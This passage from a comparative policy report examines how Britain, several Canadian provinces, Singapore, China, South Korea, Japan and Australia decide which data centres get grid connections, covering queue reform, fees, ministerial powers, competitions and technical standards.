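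Network companies used to handle connection applications in the order they arrived. This worked while there were few, but joining the queue was cheap, and stalled projects held up others that were ready to build. Ofgem approved a new process in April 2025, according to NESO's *About Connections Reform*. A project now gets a confirmed connection agreement only if it passes a test called Gate 2.

To pass, every project must show enough progress on land and planning permission. Power stations and batteries must also fit the government's Clean Power 2030 plan, which sets out how much of each technology each region needs. NESO applied the test to projects already in the queue, and more than 300 GW of generation and storage lost priority.

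Data centres had to show that they were ready, but the government had no plan for how many the country needed or where. This is probably one reason the first phase concentrated on generation and storage, as HSF Kramer (2026) describes. Another reason was timing. The transmission queue contained only 17 GW of demand in November 2024, but 97 GW by June 2025, two months after Ofgem approved the reform.

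NESO then closed the transmission queue to new applications. When it reopens, developers will apply in fixed windows, probably twice a year. The government wants stricter rules for data centres in place first, because it expects another surge.

### A queue larger than national demand

Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on speculative data-centre projects, puts the combined demand queue for transmission and distribution at 125 GW in June 2025, up from 41 GW seven months earlier. Around 315 data-centre projects accounted for about 73 GW of the queue. Great Britain's peak demand was 45 GW. Campbell's *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Ofgem counted 75.8 GW across 373 data-centre projects, with 8.2 GW due to connect by 2030.

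Ofgem estimates that building the 73 GW would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. That is more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

Land prices help explain the surge. A plot with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than one without, and an application costs little more than the studies it requires. Some developers therefore seek connections for several sites but need to sell only one or two to make a good return. Between May 2024 and August 2025, other developers switched projects totalling at least 9 GW in the transmission queue from batteries to data centres.

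### The proposed fee and milestones

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed a "commitment fee" for data centres above 40 MW. A developer would post security of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW when it accepted a connection offer. It would get the security back when the site switched on, but would pay the fee if it withdrew or reduced its request before then. For our 300 MW site, the security would be between £71 million and £214 million. The non-refundable charge that Texas dropped would have cost the same site $15 million.

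The fee would also apply to projects already in the queue. Of the 120 respondents to an earlier consultation, 76 supported a fee, but only 18 backed the version Ofgem chose. More preferred to recover the money in stages or to post security that rose over time. Ofgem chose a single sum mainly because it is simple to administer and deters speculators at the start.

If the security is a single sum, a developer whose project is failing may stay in the queue to avoid losing it. Ofgem's second proposal, a set of milestones, would help to remove such projects. Developers would have to show that they had a credible customer for the computing, had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and had the money and skill to finish. A project that fell short could lose its place in the queue.

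Under the customer test, network companies would learn who will use the computers, which the Texas audit did not cover. The test could also cause problems for legitimate companies that build data centres before finding tenants. Ofgem proposed separate requirements for sites that a developer intends to lease or sell.

Ofgem planned to make its decisions later in 2026. The fee was still a proposal on 20 November, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

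Some evidence suggests that removing weak projects helps the rest. Ofgem says the wider reform has brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and it expects a similar effect on demand. But Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that projects still need physical work between a connection offer and switch-on.

### What the 2025 act lets ministers change

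The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections affect the queue.

| Section | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Energy secretary or Ofgem | Change licences, industry codes and the methods NESO uses to order the queue |
| 17 | Energy secretary or Ofgem | Direct NESO or a network company to change customers' connection agreements |
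| 18 | Energy secretary | Designate strategic plans that NESO and network companies must consider |

Ministers and Ofgem can use sections 14 and 17 only to improve the process for managing connections, but under the act this may include changing the order of connections. Both powers last until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). The power to designate plans has no end date.

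NESO must "have regard to" a designated plan, so it must consider the plan but need not always follow it. Ministers can make the plan's priorities more binding by also using section 14 to write them into NESO's own rules.

These powers go well beyond what Governor Abbott could do by writing to the Texas regulator. A British minister can change the rules for the whole queue or have NESO rewrite a particular developer's contract. A developer that lost its place could still go to court and argue, for example, that favouring a rival did nothing to improve the connection process. These three sections do not require ministers to favour data centres, so a later government could presumably use sections 14 and 17 to move them down the queue.

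The government is also considering a connection condition that would require very large users, such as data centres, to let NESO limit their demand when the system is under stress. This would be separate from the rota cuts that Britain can impose in a national emergency.

### Does AI Growth Zone status move a site up the queue?

An AI Growth Zone is an area that central government has chosen for large AI data centres. There are five, and each should be able to support more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Developers in a zone can expect lower energy bills and help with their grid connections. Zone status is separate from the government's 2024 designation of all UK data centres as critical national infrastructure.

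Growth Zone status did not originally change a project's place in the queue. In March 2026, NESO and the network companies still had no power to put particular demand projects first. A site in a zone could get help from the Connections Accelerator Service, through which officials, Ofgem, NESO and network companies look for a faster way to connect, such as non-firm supply or power in stages. The service does not guarantee an earlier connection date.

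The government proposed in March to publish a list of strategic projects, including the zones, and to change NESO's rules to favour them. NESO could then reserve future capacity for a listed project, give it capacity that others had released, and place it ahead of others when planning the network for a new batch of applications. Suppose two 300 MW data centres are waiting for capacity at the same substation, and only the later applicant is listed. If a third project leaves the queue, the later applicant could get the freed capacity first. These changes would apply first to the transmission network.

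HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, is voluntary, but strategic data centres must meet its five tests to get this government support. They have to cover the energy costs they create, invest in the local community, meet environmental standards, create jobs and contribute to national security. For example, a new site's total energy use should be no more than 1.3 times what its computing equipment uses.

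In return, a "Ministerial Control Centre" chaired by the AI minister would help strategic sites get power sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). The government would reserve and reallocate capacity, and help these sites take over other data centres' contracts for connections before 2030. A few "exceptionally strategic" projects could use temporary on-site generation until their grid connection was ready.

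The covenant left "strategic data centre" to be defined later. Lawyers told Law360 that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment decisions (*UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*). A developer in a Growth Zone can expect to be high on any list, but one with a similar site elsewhere cannot yet tell whether it will qualify.

### Taking the planning decision to national level

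Local authorities normally grant planning permission for data centres. In October 2025 the government laid draft regulations before Parliament to let developers ask for a national decision instead, according to techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. The developer asks the Secretary of State to direct the project into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008. If the Secretary of State agrees, the Planning Inspectorate examines the application and a minister decides it.

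The government published a *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) in October to guide these decisions in England. It includes a presumption in favour of consent, which a committee of MPs planned to examine at its first hearing on 7 December, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). The public consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

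Unlike a developer in Loudoun County, an English developer may therefore be able to build on its chosen site even if the local council objects. National consent should also help a developer get a grid connection, because NESO considers planning progress when deciding whether a project is ready.

### Should AI sites go first?

The Treasury bases its case for priority on national security and economic resilience. It estimates that the UK needs 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. The country now has about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds. As the health service and the armed forces come to depend on AI, ministers want some of the computing to be in the UK in case global supply becomes constrained. A first-come, first-served queue does not reflect these concerns, and a data centre connected in 2035 would come too late for the 2030 target.

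However, the 8.2 GW of data centres already due to connect by 2030 is more than the Treasury says is needed. The case for priority therefore depends on many of those projects being speculative or unsuitable for AI. Ofgem's evidence makes this plausible. If the fee and milestones remove the speculative projects, serious AI developers would have access to more capacity even without special treatment. It would make sense to estimate how much more before ministers promote individual sites.

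When capacity is scarce, giving one customer priority also delays others, so a business that is not on the government's priority list could wait longer because a data centre overtook it. The government says the list could include charging hubs for electric vehicles and factories that switch to electricity, as well as AI sites. Ofgem warned in August that new data-centre projects risked holding up investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

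Factories may have a stronger case than data centres on jobs. The government wants network companies to favour projects that create high-quality jobs, but Clark and colleagues note that a £10 billion data-centre campus in Blyth, in north-east England, is expected to create only 400 permanent jobs on site. The Treasury's security argument does not depend on employment, so ministers will have to decide how much weight to give jobs and security when a factory and a data centre want the same capacity.

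Environmental campaigners object to the growth itself. Campbell, of the campaign group Foxglove, argues that even a fraction of the proposed data centres would place a huge burden on energy supplies and greatly increase climate pollution. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). Bot Mutiny found that it contains no penalty for failing a test. A developer still waiting for an early connection has a strong reason to comply, but the government would have much less leverage once the site had power.

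## Where do governments choose which data centres get power? Canada and Singapore

Several Canadian provinces and Singapore already choose which large users get power, partly based on what they will use it for, while British ministers are still working out how to prioritise favoured data centres. Each Canadian province regulates electricity within its own borders, so none faces a dispute like the one between FERC and the American states.

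### Quebec's ministerial authorisations

Since 2023, Hydro-Québec, Quebec's provincially owned utility, has needed authorisation from the minister responsible for the economy and energy before it supplies a project of 5 MW or more. For cryptocurrency mining, the threshold is 50 kW, according to the law firm BLG (2026). A further act in June 2025 strengthened the minister's role.

A developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its request for power into smaller ones. RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* (2026) describes a regulation under which the distributor adds each new request to the power it has promised the same customer over the previous four years for the same site and use. A data centre that obtained 3 MW in 2024 and wants another 2 MW in 2026 therefore needs authorisation.

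The ministry made its first selection in August 2023, from projects submitted by the end of March. It gave nearly 1,000 MW to 11 projects, according to CTV News' *Quebec authorizes nearly 1,000 megawatts of electricity for 11 industrial projects*. Most were in manufacturing, battery supply and bioenergy, and one was a data centre that Vantage planned at Pointe-Claire, near Montreal. The minister's office listed the criteria as grid capacity, economic and regional benefits, environmental and social effects, and consistency with government policy. The last criterion is broad enough for a minister to favour a different industry in the next round without changing the law.

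Applicants also have to say how much of their demand they could cut at peak times. Hydro-Québec's application form, *Development project of 5 MW or more*, states that these answers become contract terms if the application succeeds, which should discourage developers from promising more flexibility than they can deliver.

Quebec wants to set prices by end use as well. In February 2026 Hydro-Québec asked the province's energy regulator to approve a rate of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for new data centres above 5 MW, roughly double what other large users pay, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Hydro-Québec proposes doubling electricity rates for energy-hungry data centres* (2026). A 300 MW site would pay about C$340 million a year at full load.

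### The cryptocurrency case in British Columbia

The most useful court ruling on choosing customers by how they use electricity comes from British Columbia. BC Hydro, a provincially owned utility, provides about 95% of the province's electrical service and has a duty to serve customers without undue discrimination. In December 2022 the provincial Cabinet directed the regulator, the British Columbia Utilities Commission, to suspend that duty for 18 months for new cryptocurrency mines. BC Hydro then removed two 150 MW sites planned by the forestry company Conifex from its connection queue.

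Conifex sued and lost, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed its appeal in March 2025 in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025). Conifex argued that refusing service because of how a customer used electricity was undue discrimination, which the commission had no power to allow. It cited a 1907 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a city that charged distilleries more for water. It also pointed out that BC Hydro's tariffs would make Conifex pay for its own connection, so other customers would bear no cost. It argued, too, that the commission could lift the duty to serve only after a hearing, and none had been held.

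The court gave two independent answers on discrimination. The narrower one was that a utility may treat end uses differently when their consumption patterns differ in ways that affect costs or supply. Cryptocurrency mines run almost constantly, and Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million MWh a year, more than twice the consumption of BC Hydro's largest customer site and almost half the projected output of Site C, a C$16 billion dam. Paying for the connection would not compensate other customers if the extra demand raised everyone's rates. The court found support in the commission's own decisions, which had approved a special rate for ships that plug in at port but refused a discount for poorer households because poverty is a personal characteristic rather than a feature of their electricity use.

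More broadly, the discrimination complaint failed because Cabinet did not have to follow the commission's rules on discrimination. The Utilities Commission Act lets Cabinet direct the commission "despite any other provision", with narrow exceptions. Cabinet could therefore reasonably use this power for wider energy policy, provided it respected the act's general aims. The complaint about a hearing failed because of the same provision, since the commission would have had to obey Cabinet whatever the outcome.

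The ruling is narrow. Canadian courts defer to governments on this kind of question, so the judges asked only whether Cabinet's view of its powers was reasonable. The measure was also temporary, and the lower-court judge had said a complete moratorium would need new legislation.

By the time of the appeal, Conifex had dropped cryptocurrency and wanted to use both sites for AI. It said this made no difference to its connection requests. If Conifex is right, the court's narrower answer can justify restricting both industries, but not giving power to AI while denying it to cryptocurrency. A government that wants to choose between two kinds of computing with the same electrical profile needs a policy-making power or a statute that names them.

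### British Columbia's competition for power

In May 2024, British Columbia's legislature gave Cabinet express authority over electricity supply to cryptocurrency mines. The *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* extended that authority to data storage and processing, including for AI, and to hydrogen for export. For any of these purposes, Cabinet can ban supply indefinitely, cap it, set its price or make customers compete for it. Cabinet's regulations override most of the Utilities Commission Act and all of the commission's previous decisions.

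Cabinet has treated the industries differently. BC Hydro is banned from supplying new cryptocurrency projects, and the government said in October 2025 that it would make the ban permanent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *British Columbia proposes new power rules for AI data centres* (2025). Data centres have to compete for a fixed amount of power, unlike mines, forestry, manufacturing and liquefied natural gas plants. The government argues in its *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) that data centres need power faster than BC Hydro can plan for it and bring fewer benefits than electrifying traditional industries.

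The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) makes 300 MW available for AI data centres and 100 MW for conventional ones over two years from 1 February 2026. In the third year, the limits are 150 MW for AI and 50 MW for conventional data centres. AI projects can use any power left over from the conventional allocation, but not vice versa. The rules apply to requests of at least 10 MW, and no request may exceed 145 MW, so our 300 MW site could get less than half the power it needs. Conifex's sites, at 150 MW each, would also slightly exceed the limit.

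A site counts as an AI data centre if at least 10% of its electricity is for AI computing and the data storage and equipment that support it. This threshold is low enough that many ordinary commercial sites would qualify as their customers adopt AI, so the separate allowance for conventional data centres may attract few applicants.

BC Hydro runs the competition but may consider only the factors listed in the regulation. BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026) gives their weights.

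| Criterion | Weight | What BC Hydro considers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 30% | Cost of service, revenue and the amount of curtailment on offer |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the applicant was formed, foreign control and access, and the share of the site set aside for sovereign computing |
| Economic and community benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, and use of former industrial land |
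| First Nations benefits | 10% | Ownership stakes, jobs, contracts and letters of support |
| Environment | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, and readiness to reuse heat |

To enter, an applicant must offer to pay at least 10% more than the standard rate, post security of C$25,000 per MW and accept curtailment without compensation. At a minimum, it must offer to cut 10% of its requested load for 144 hours a year, in events of at least four hours. A 145 MW site would have to cut 14.5 MW, losing less than 0.2% of its annual electricity consumption. Applicants can improve their score by offering a higher premium or more curtailment. The province says it reduced both the price premium and the curtailment requirement after consultation.

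Projects already in the queue could keep their places while they competed, but BC Hydro would remove any that lost. The regulation exempted projects that had signed an agreement for the final study, or paid a design deposit for a lower-voltage connection, before February 2026. BC Hydro aimed to announce the winners in mid-September.

### Ontario's approval power

Ontario used to require utilities to connect data centres "indiscriminately", in the words of a government release that appears in Michael Parsa MPP's *Ontario’s Energy Plan Unlocking Opportunities in the Digital Economy*. An act that became law on 11 December 2025 now forbids owners of transmission and distribution lines from connecting or reconnecting a "specified load facility" that does not meet requirements set by regulation. Mondaq's *The Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025* calls this an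 exception to the principle of non-discrimination in the province's electricity system. The requirements can include job creation and economic development, according to Cassels' *Powering Innovation*.

The act leaves the most important details to Cabinet regulation, including which data centres need approval. Cabinet had not made that regulation by late August 2026, according to Wildeboer Dellelce's *Ontario Releases Draft Data Centre Playbook for Public Comment* (2026). The draft playbook proposes two assessments for each project. One would examine whether the grid can serve the site and whether the developer will pay the full cost, and would probably favour developers that bring their own generation. The other would judge the project's strategic value for economic development, data security and sovereignty, and the host community. It would favour Canadian-owned and operated data centres,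 and would matter most when projects compete for scarce capacity.

Unlike British Columbia, Ontario has not proposed a fixed amount of power for data centres, and its draft does not say how much weight each of the three areas carries. A developer could therefore find it hard to predict the result or to show afterwards that the government had misapplied its criteria. These decisions could affect a large amount of demand. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) estimates that data centres seeking connections could need more than 10,000 MW, compared with a recent peak demand in the province of about 25,000 MW.

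The ministry also proposed a separate electricity rate for new data centres, which would have left existing ones on their current terms. By December the province wanted both new and existing data centres to pay the full cost of their electricity and infrastructure (Kervin, 2026, *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres*).

Similarly, New Brunswick plans a five-point test for data centres, including those already under review, and legislation to give the province more control over electricity deals, according to Kervin (2026) in *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*.

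### Alberta's temporary limit

Alberta has a competitive electricity market, and private companies own much of its generation and transmission. In June 2025 its grid operator, the Alberta Electric System Operator, set a temporary limit of 1,200 MW on new large-load connections, citing reliability. Data centres had requested more than 16,000 MW. The operator divided the capacity among projects that were far enough advanced and did not score them on jobs or data sovereignty, so this was closer to rationing than to selection by end use.

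Legislation in late 2025 then allowed Alberta to give priority to data centres that bring their own new generation, much as PJM later tried to do. Alberta could write this preference into provincial law, so it avoided the jurisdictional objection that PJM met at FERC.

In November 2026 Alberta also proposed to keep data centres at least 600 metres from homes and to limit building on farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen (2026), in *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). These rules would affect where data centres can be built but would not determine which ones get grid capacity.

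### Singapore's calls for applications

Singapore selects data centres mainly through its control of land. The state owns most of the island, and in 2019 it stopped releasing land for data centres and paused their development on existing state land. It was concerned about their electricity use, which reached about 7% of the national total by 2020. The pause ended in January 2022.

The government then began to award capacity through competitions run by the Economic Development Board, which promotes investment, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the digital sector. The first call, in 2022, required very efficient buildings, with the same 1.3 limit on energy use as Britain's covenant, and asked applicants to show what they would contribute to the economy. In July 2023 the agencies chose four of more than 20 proposals and awarded them a total of about 80 MW. The winners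 were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

In 2024 the government promised at least 300 MW more, with further capacity for operators that use green energy. The agencies opened a second call for at least 200 MW in December 2025. They tightened the efficiency ratio to 1.25 and asked applicants to obtain at least half of their power from green sources. Like British Columbia, Singapore offers less capacity in a whole round than one large AI campus would need, so developers of the biggest sites have to look elsewhere, such as neighbouring Malaysia.

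### Does selection depend on public ownership or on statute?

Public ownership makes selection easier to carry out. A minister in Quebec can work with a single utility that the province controls, and Singapore can refuse to lease a plot without interfering in the electricity market. But in the Conifex case, the court relied on Cabinet's statutory power to direct the commission, not on the province's ownership of BC Hydro, which still had to follow the law on undue discrimination.

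The newer Canadian laws do not depend on ownership either. British Columbia's act covers supply by any "public utility", although Cabinet has so far applied the data-centre rules only to BC Hydro. Ontario's connection ban applies to every company that owns transmission or distribution lines. An express statute therefore seems to matter more than ownership. In the distillery case, the city lost because the law that gave it power over water rates did not authorise that kind of discrimination. A provincial legislature can authorise it, but an American state or EU member state that did so would still have to comply with federal or EU law on discrimination.

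Developers can still challenge how a government uses its power. In British Columbia, a losing applicant could argue that BC Hydro considered something outside the closed list or ignored one of the required criteria. Quebec's criteria give a losing applicant weaker grounds for a challenge, because a court would have difficulty overruling a minister on whether a project is consistent with government policy.

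## How do China, South Korea, Japan and Australia control data-centre connections?

China, South Korea, Japan and Australia rely more on general rules about how much energy a large site may use, where it should be built and how it must operate on the grid. Quebec and British Columbia instead compare applicants and choose among them.

| Country | Main decision-maker | Main instrument | Size at which it applies |
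|---|---|---|---|
| China | National planning agency and local governments | Energy review before construction | In Guizhou province, about 9 MW of steady demand for provincial review |
| South Korea | Energy ministry | Grid impact assessment | 10 MW, as reported |
| Japan | Regional network companies, with ministry guidance | Maps and planning that steer developers to spare capacity | No single threshold |
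| Australia | Network companies, under national market rules | Technical standards for connection | All sites on transmission lines; under a draft rule, 100 MW and above on local networks |

### China's energy review

A company in China must justify a large data centre's energy use before building it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency, sets the rules for this review in Decree 31. The decree took effect on 1 September 2025, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). It covers investment projects in general, and UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission* describes approval as an essential condition for building, completing and operating them.

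Local governments handle most of the reviews. Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, sets out the process in its rules for applying the decree, the *贵州省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*. Provincial officials review any project that will use energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year. For a site that runs on electricity, that is about 81,000 MWh a year, or a constant load of about 9 MW. City governments review many of the smaller projects, and those below 1,000 tonnes need no separate review.

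The NDRC itself reviews projects in "key fields" that reach 500,000 tonnes. Officials convert a project's electricity use into tonnes of coal in two ways and use the higher result. If they count the coal that a power station would burn, at roughly 0.3 tonnes per MWh, then at full load our 300 MW site would reach nearly 800,000 tonnes and a site of about 190 MW would reach the threshold. But Guizhou's rules leave the choice of fields to the NDRC and do not specify whether they include data centres.

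The developer's report must cover the project's energy use, renewable power supply, main equipment and effect on local energy and carbon targets. Reviewers check the equipment against efficiency standards and consider whether the project would prevent the area from meeting its carbon target. An efficient data centre could therefore be rejected because of other local industries' emissions. The province can also stop accepting applications from a city that is far behind on its targets, which would work much like a local moratorium.

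Approval lapses if construction has not started within two years. The developer must apply again for any major change to the site's location, size or main energy-using equipment. Officials inspect the project around the time it opens, and can later order corrections if its energy use or emissions exceed the approved level by 10%. Officials can order a company that builds without approval to stop, and the government can close the site if the company does not correct the violation.

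A developer that passes the review still has to arrange a grid connection with the local grid company. Some physical work can come before the review. The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) does not count levelling a site or bringing in water and electricity as the start of construction.

### National computing hubs

Chinese planners also try to decide which region a data centre goes to. In 2022 the government launched "east data, west computing", a project to move data processing from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, which has large solar and wind farms. Western sites are meant to take work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage backup and offline analysis, while services that need a fast response stay in the east.

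The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 plan for greener data centres, prioritised national hub clusters for new large sites. It also said a city should in principle plan no new large data centres if its existing ones had been open for at least a year and had filled less than half of their rack space. The British and Texan rules, by contrast, target projects that never get built.

By November 2025 the NDRC had taken a firmer position. *新能源高质量消纳“施工图”出炉* (Wang, 2025) reports that new large sites must in principle locate inside the ten clusters, which are spread across eight hubs. "In principle" lets officials make exceptions, and the results so far are modest. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that most Chinese data centres are still in the east, where about 70% of the electricity comes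 from coal.

The government also set an efficiency target for large data centres, which were to use no more than 1.25 times the energy of their computing equipment by 2025. Singapore's second call used the same ratio. The average was 1.48 at the end of an earlier three-year plan, according to Yuan.

China's latest energy plan calls for connecting data centres to green power, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that the government sees computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar output. China's controls therefore don't mean that Beijing wants data centres to use less electricity overall, and a large site that would be unwelcome near Shanghai may be welcome in the right province.

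### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

The Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times story carried by Il Sole 24 Ore. Sites with chips from Nvidia or other foreign suppliers do not qualify. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running domestic chips, most of which use more energy for the same work.

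Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports a reduced price of about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At that price, our 300 MW site would pay a little over 1 billion yuan a year at full load, and a full 50% discount would save it the same amount. All three provinces host national computing hubs, so the offer also supports the location policy.

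Unlike every other power term described so far, the discount depends on who made a data centre's chips. MISO's proposed class for computing loads depends on electrical equipment, and British Columbia's rules depend on whether a site does AI work. To apply the discount, a province would need to know which chips a data centre contains, but the story, which relies on unnamed sources, does not explain how officials check. A site with foreign chips can apparently still get power at the normal price, so the discount is an incentive and not a condition of connection.

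Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly Chinese officials apply these rules. Some cities publish information about their inspections. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists online checks of at least two data-centre projects in December 2025, neither of which had broken the rules. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) included data centres with more than 800 standard racks in that year's energy inspections. These documents show that officials monitor particular sites, but not how many applications they reject or how often they persuade a developer to go elsewhere before it applies.

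### South Korea's grid impact assessment

South Korea has a similar problem to China's. Demand is concentrated around the capital, while much of the spare land and generation is elsewhere. Its main response is the Special Act on the Activation of Distributed Energy, which took effect in June 2024 (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*). The act requires large electricity users to have their effect on the grid assessed.

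The threshold for the power system impact assessment is 10 MW, according to *Trends in the "Power System Impact Assessment"*, a post by the industry company Daou Data Centers. A developer has to complete the assessment before it can get development approval. The draft rules that Shin & Kim (2024) describe included scoring tables for each item. A data centre may have to take corrective measures as a result of the assessment, according to Legal 500.

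Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance* reports that the assessment's criteria extend beyond grid infrastructure to jobs and company finances. In this respect, it resembles the selection processes in Canada. Developers complained that they had to prepare an assessment without knowing how much power was available in the area, and the industry called the law "virtually a ban". The ministry responsible at the time revised its draft, provided for outside agents to carry out the evaluation, and considered exempting some areas.

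The government began a pilot in August 2024, and by early December no operator had been told it had passed, Asia Business Daily reported. That alone is weak evidence of a ban, because four months is less than National Grid in New York allows for one impact study and the number of refusals is unclear. The industry's complaint became more persuasive in 2025, when Daou Data Centers, which has an interest in looser rules, reported that operators were still saying no new data centre had been approved for a grid connection.

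Moving demand away from Seoul will also work only if other regions have enough power. South Korea plans an 800 trillion won cluster of chip factories and AI data centres in Honam, in the south-west. The national project that includes it faces a power shortfall of 2.3 gigawatts on current trends, according to Wood Mackenzie's *South Korea's KRW 4,700 trillion AI and semiconductor mega-project*.

### Japan's maps of spare capacity

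Japan relies more on persuasion. Regional network companies, such as TEPCO Power Grid around Tokyo, handle connections under the Electricity Business Act and cannot refuse access to their wires without a legitimate reason. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) oversees them, and a national coordinating body, OCCTO, plans the lines between regions. METI has emergency powers to restrict demand, which it used after the 2011 earthquake, but these do not help it choose where a new data centre should go.

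Japan's network companies instead publish "welcome zone" maps, which show where a large customer could connect relatively quickly. These maps give developers the kind of information that developers in South Korea said they lacked. In 2025 METI and the communications ministry also brought together power companies, telecoms companies and data-centre operators to plan electricity and fibre-optic networks jointly, an effort called "Watt-Bit" collaboration.

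METI has been considering rules to stop companies from reserving grid capacity for sites they may never build. Without such rules, an area could look full on a capacity map while much of its capacity went unused. The rules would bring Japan closer to the milestones that Ofgem has proposed in Britain.

### Australia's technical standards

Australia's National Electricity Market covers the eastern and southern states. Network companies there connect customers under rules made by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the system. Data centres use about 2% of the country's electricity, and AEMO's consultants expect that share to reach 12% by 2050.

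The AEMC's main concern is that data centres could all disconnect from the grid after the same fault, as happened in Virginia. In March 2026, the AEMC's *Improving the NEM access standards* (2026) proposed a draft rule for "inverter-based loads", which connect through power electronics and whose software determines how they respond to disturbances. Large ones would have to stay connected through ("ride through") specified voltage dips and frequency changes, then return to their earlier demand. They would also have to detect signs of instability on the grid and avoid making it worse. By contrast, NERC's first standards for US data centres set no minimum requirement for ride-through.

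The standards would apply automatically to sites of 100 MW or more on a local distribution network. Below that size, the network company would decide whether to apply them based on the site's likely effect on other users. A site would count as large from 30 MW, up from 5 MW in AEMO's existing guidelines. The standards for loads already apply to every new connection on the transmission system, so our 300 MW site would have to meet them on either network.

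This may leave a gap for sites between 30 and 100 MW. The AEMC observes that network companies mainly protect their own wires and may overlook risks to the wider system, and that data centres often cluster in the same parts of a local network. Four 90 MW sites in one suburb could together cause a larger disturbance than our 300 MW site, yet the local company could choose not to apply some of the standards to them.

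The AEMC tried to align its standards with those in Texas, Ireland and Finland so that developers could reuse equipment and studies, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts*. But responses to the draft raised difficulties, so the AEMC called a technical working group in July to reconsider the tiers and ride-through limits. It moved its final decision to 29 October 2026.

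### From expectations to obligations in Australia

Australia's federal government first set voluntary expectations for data-centre developers. In May 2026, federal, state and territory energy ministers agreed that data centres should offset their demand with renewable generation and firming (capacity available when wind and solar output is low). They asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) how to achieve this.

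AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy, be flexible and pay their way* (2026) recommends requiring data centres to surrender certificates from new renewable generators to match all the electricity they use, compared with 80% in Ireland. Sites could rely on existing renewables while new ones were being built, and make up the difference later.

As in Ireland, a second condition covers hours when renewable output is low. AEMC (2026) recommends that data centres show they have enough firm capacity to meet their load, through contracts or their own storage and flexible demand.

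The AEMC also wants large data centres to register as participants in the electricity market. In March it had rejected compulsory registration for large inverter-based loads, saying this would impose substantial costs regardless of a site's effect on the system. The change makes sense given what ministers had since asked for, because a duty to hold firm capacity lasts for years and needs a regulator to enforce it, whereas a network company can check a ride-through setting under a connection agreement. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026) describes registration as the legal basis for that duty.

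On 28 July ministers agreed to make the renewable offset mandatory, but they still have to decide how. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) reports that the AEMC expects to need another 12 months after that decision for the certificate scheme and 24 to 36 months for the registration and connection reforms. New South Wales is pursuing its own controls on grid access for large loads. In *Operational integration and visibility of large inverter based loads* (2026), AEMO separately asks for rules that would let it see and manage large loads in near real time.

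Prime Minister Anthony Albanese may also have retreated from demanding renewables alone. Hannam (2026), in *Queensland's satisfaction suggests Albanese may have caved on renewables-only approach*, sees a sign of this in Queensland's apparent satisfaction after a meeting of national and state leaders in August. The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, has since taken a harder line on firm power. In October he proposed a rule change under which data centres without enough of it might have to power down to help keep the grid stable (Hannam, 2026, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*). The proposal resembles the plan that FERC rejected in PJM.

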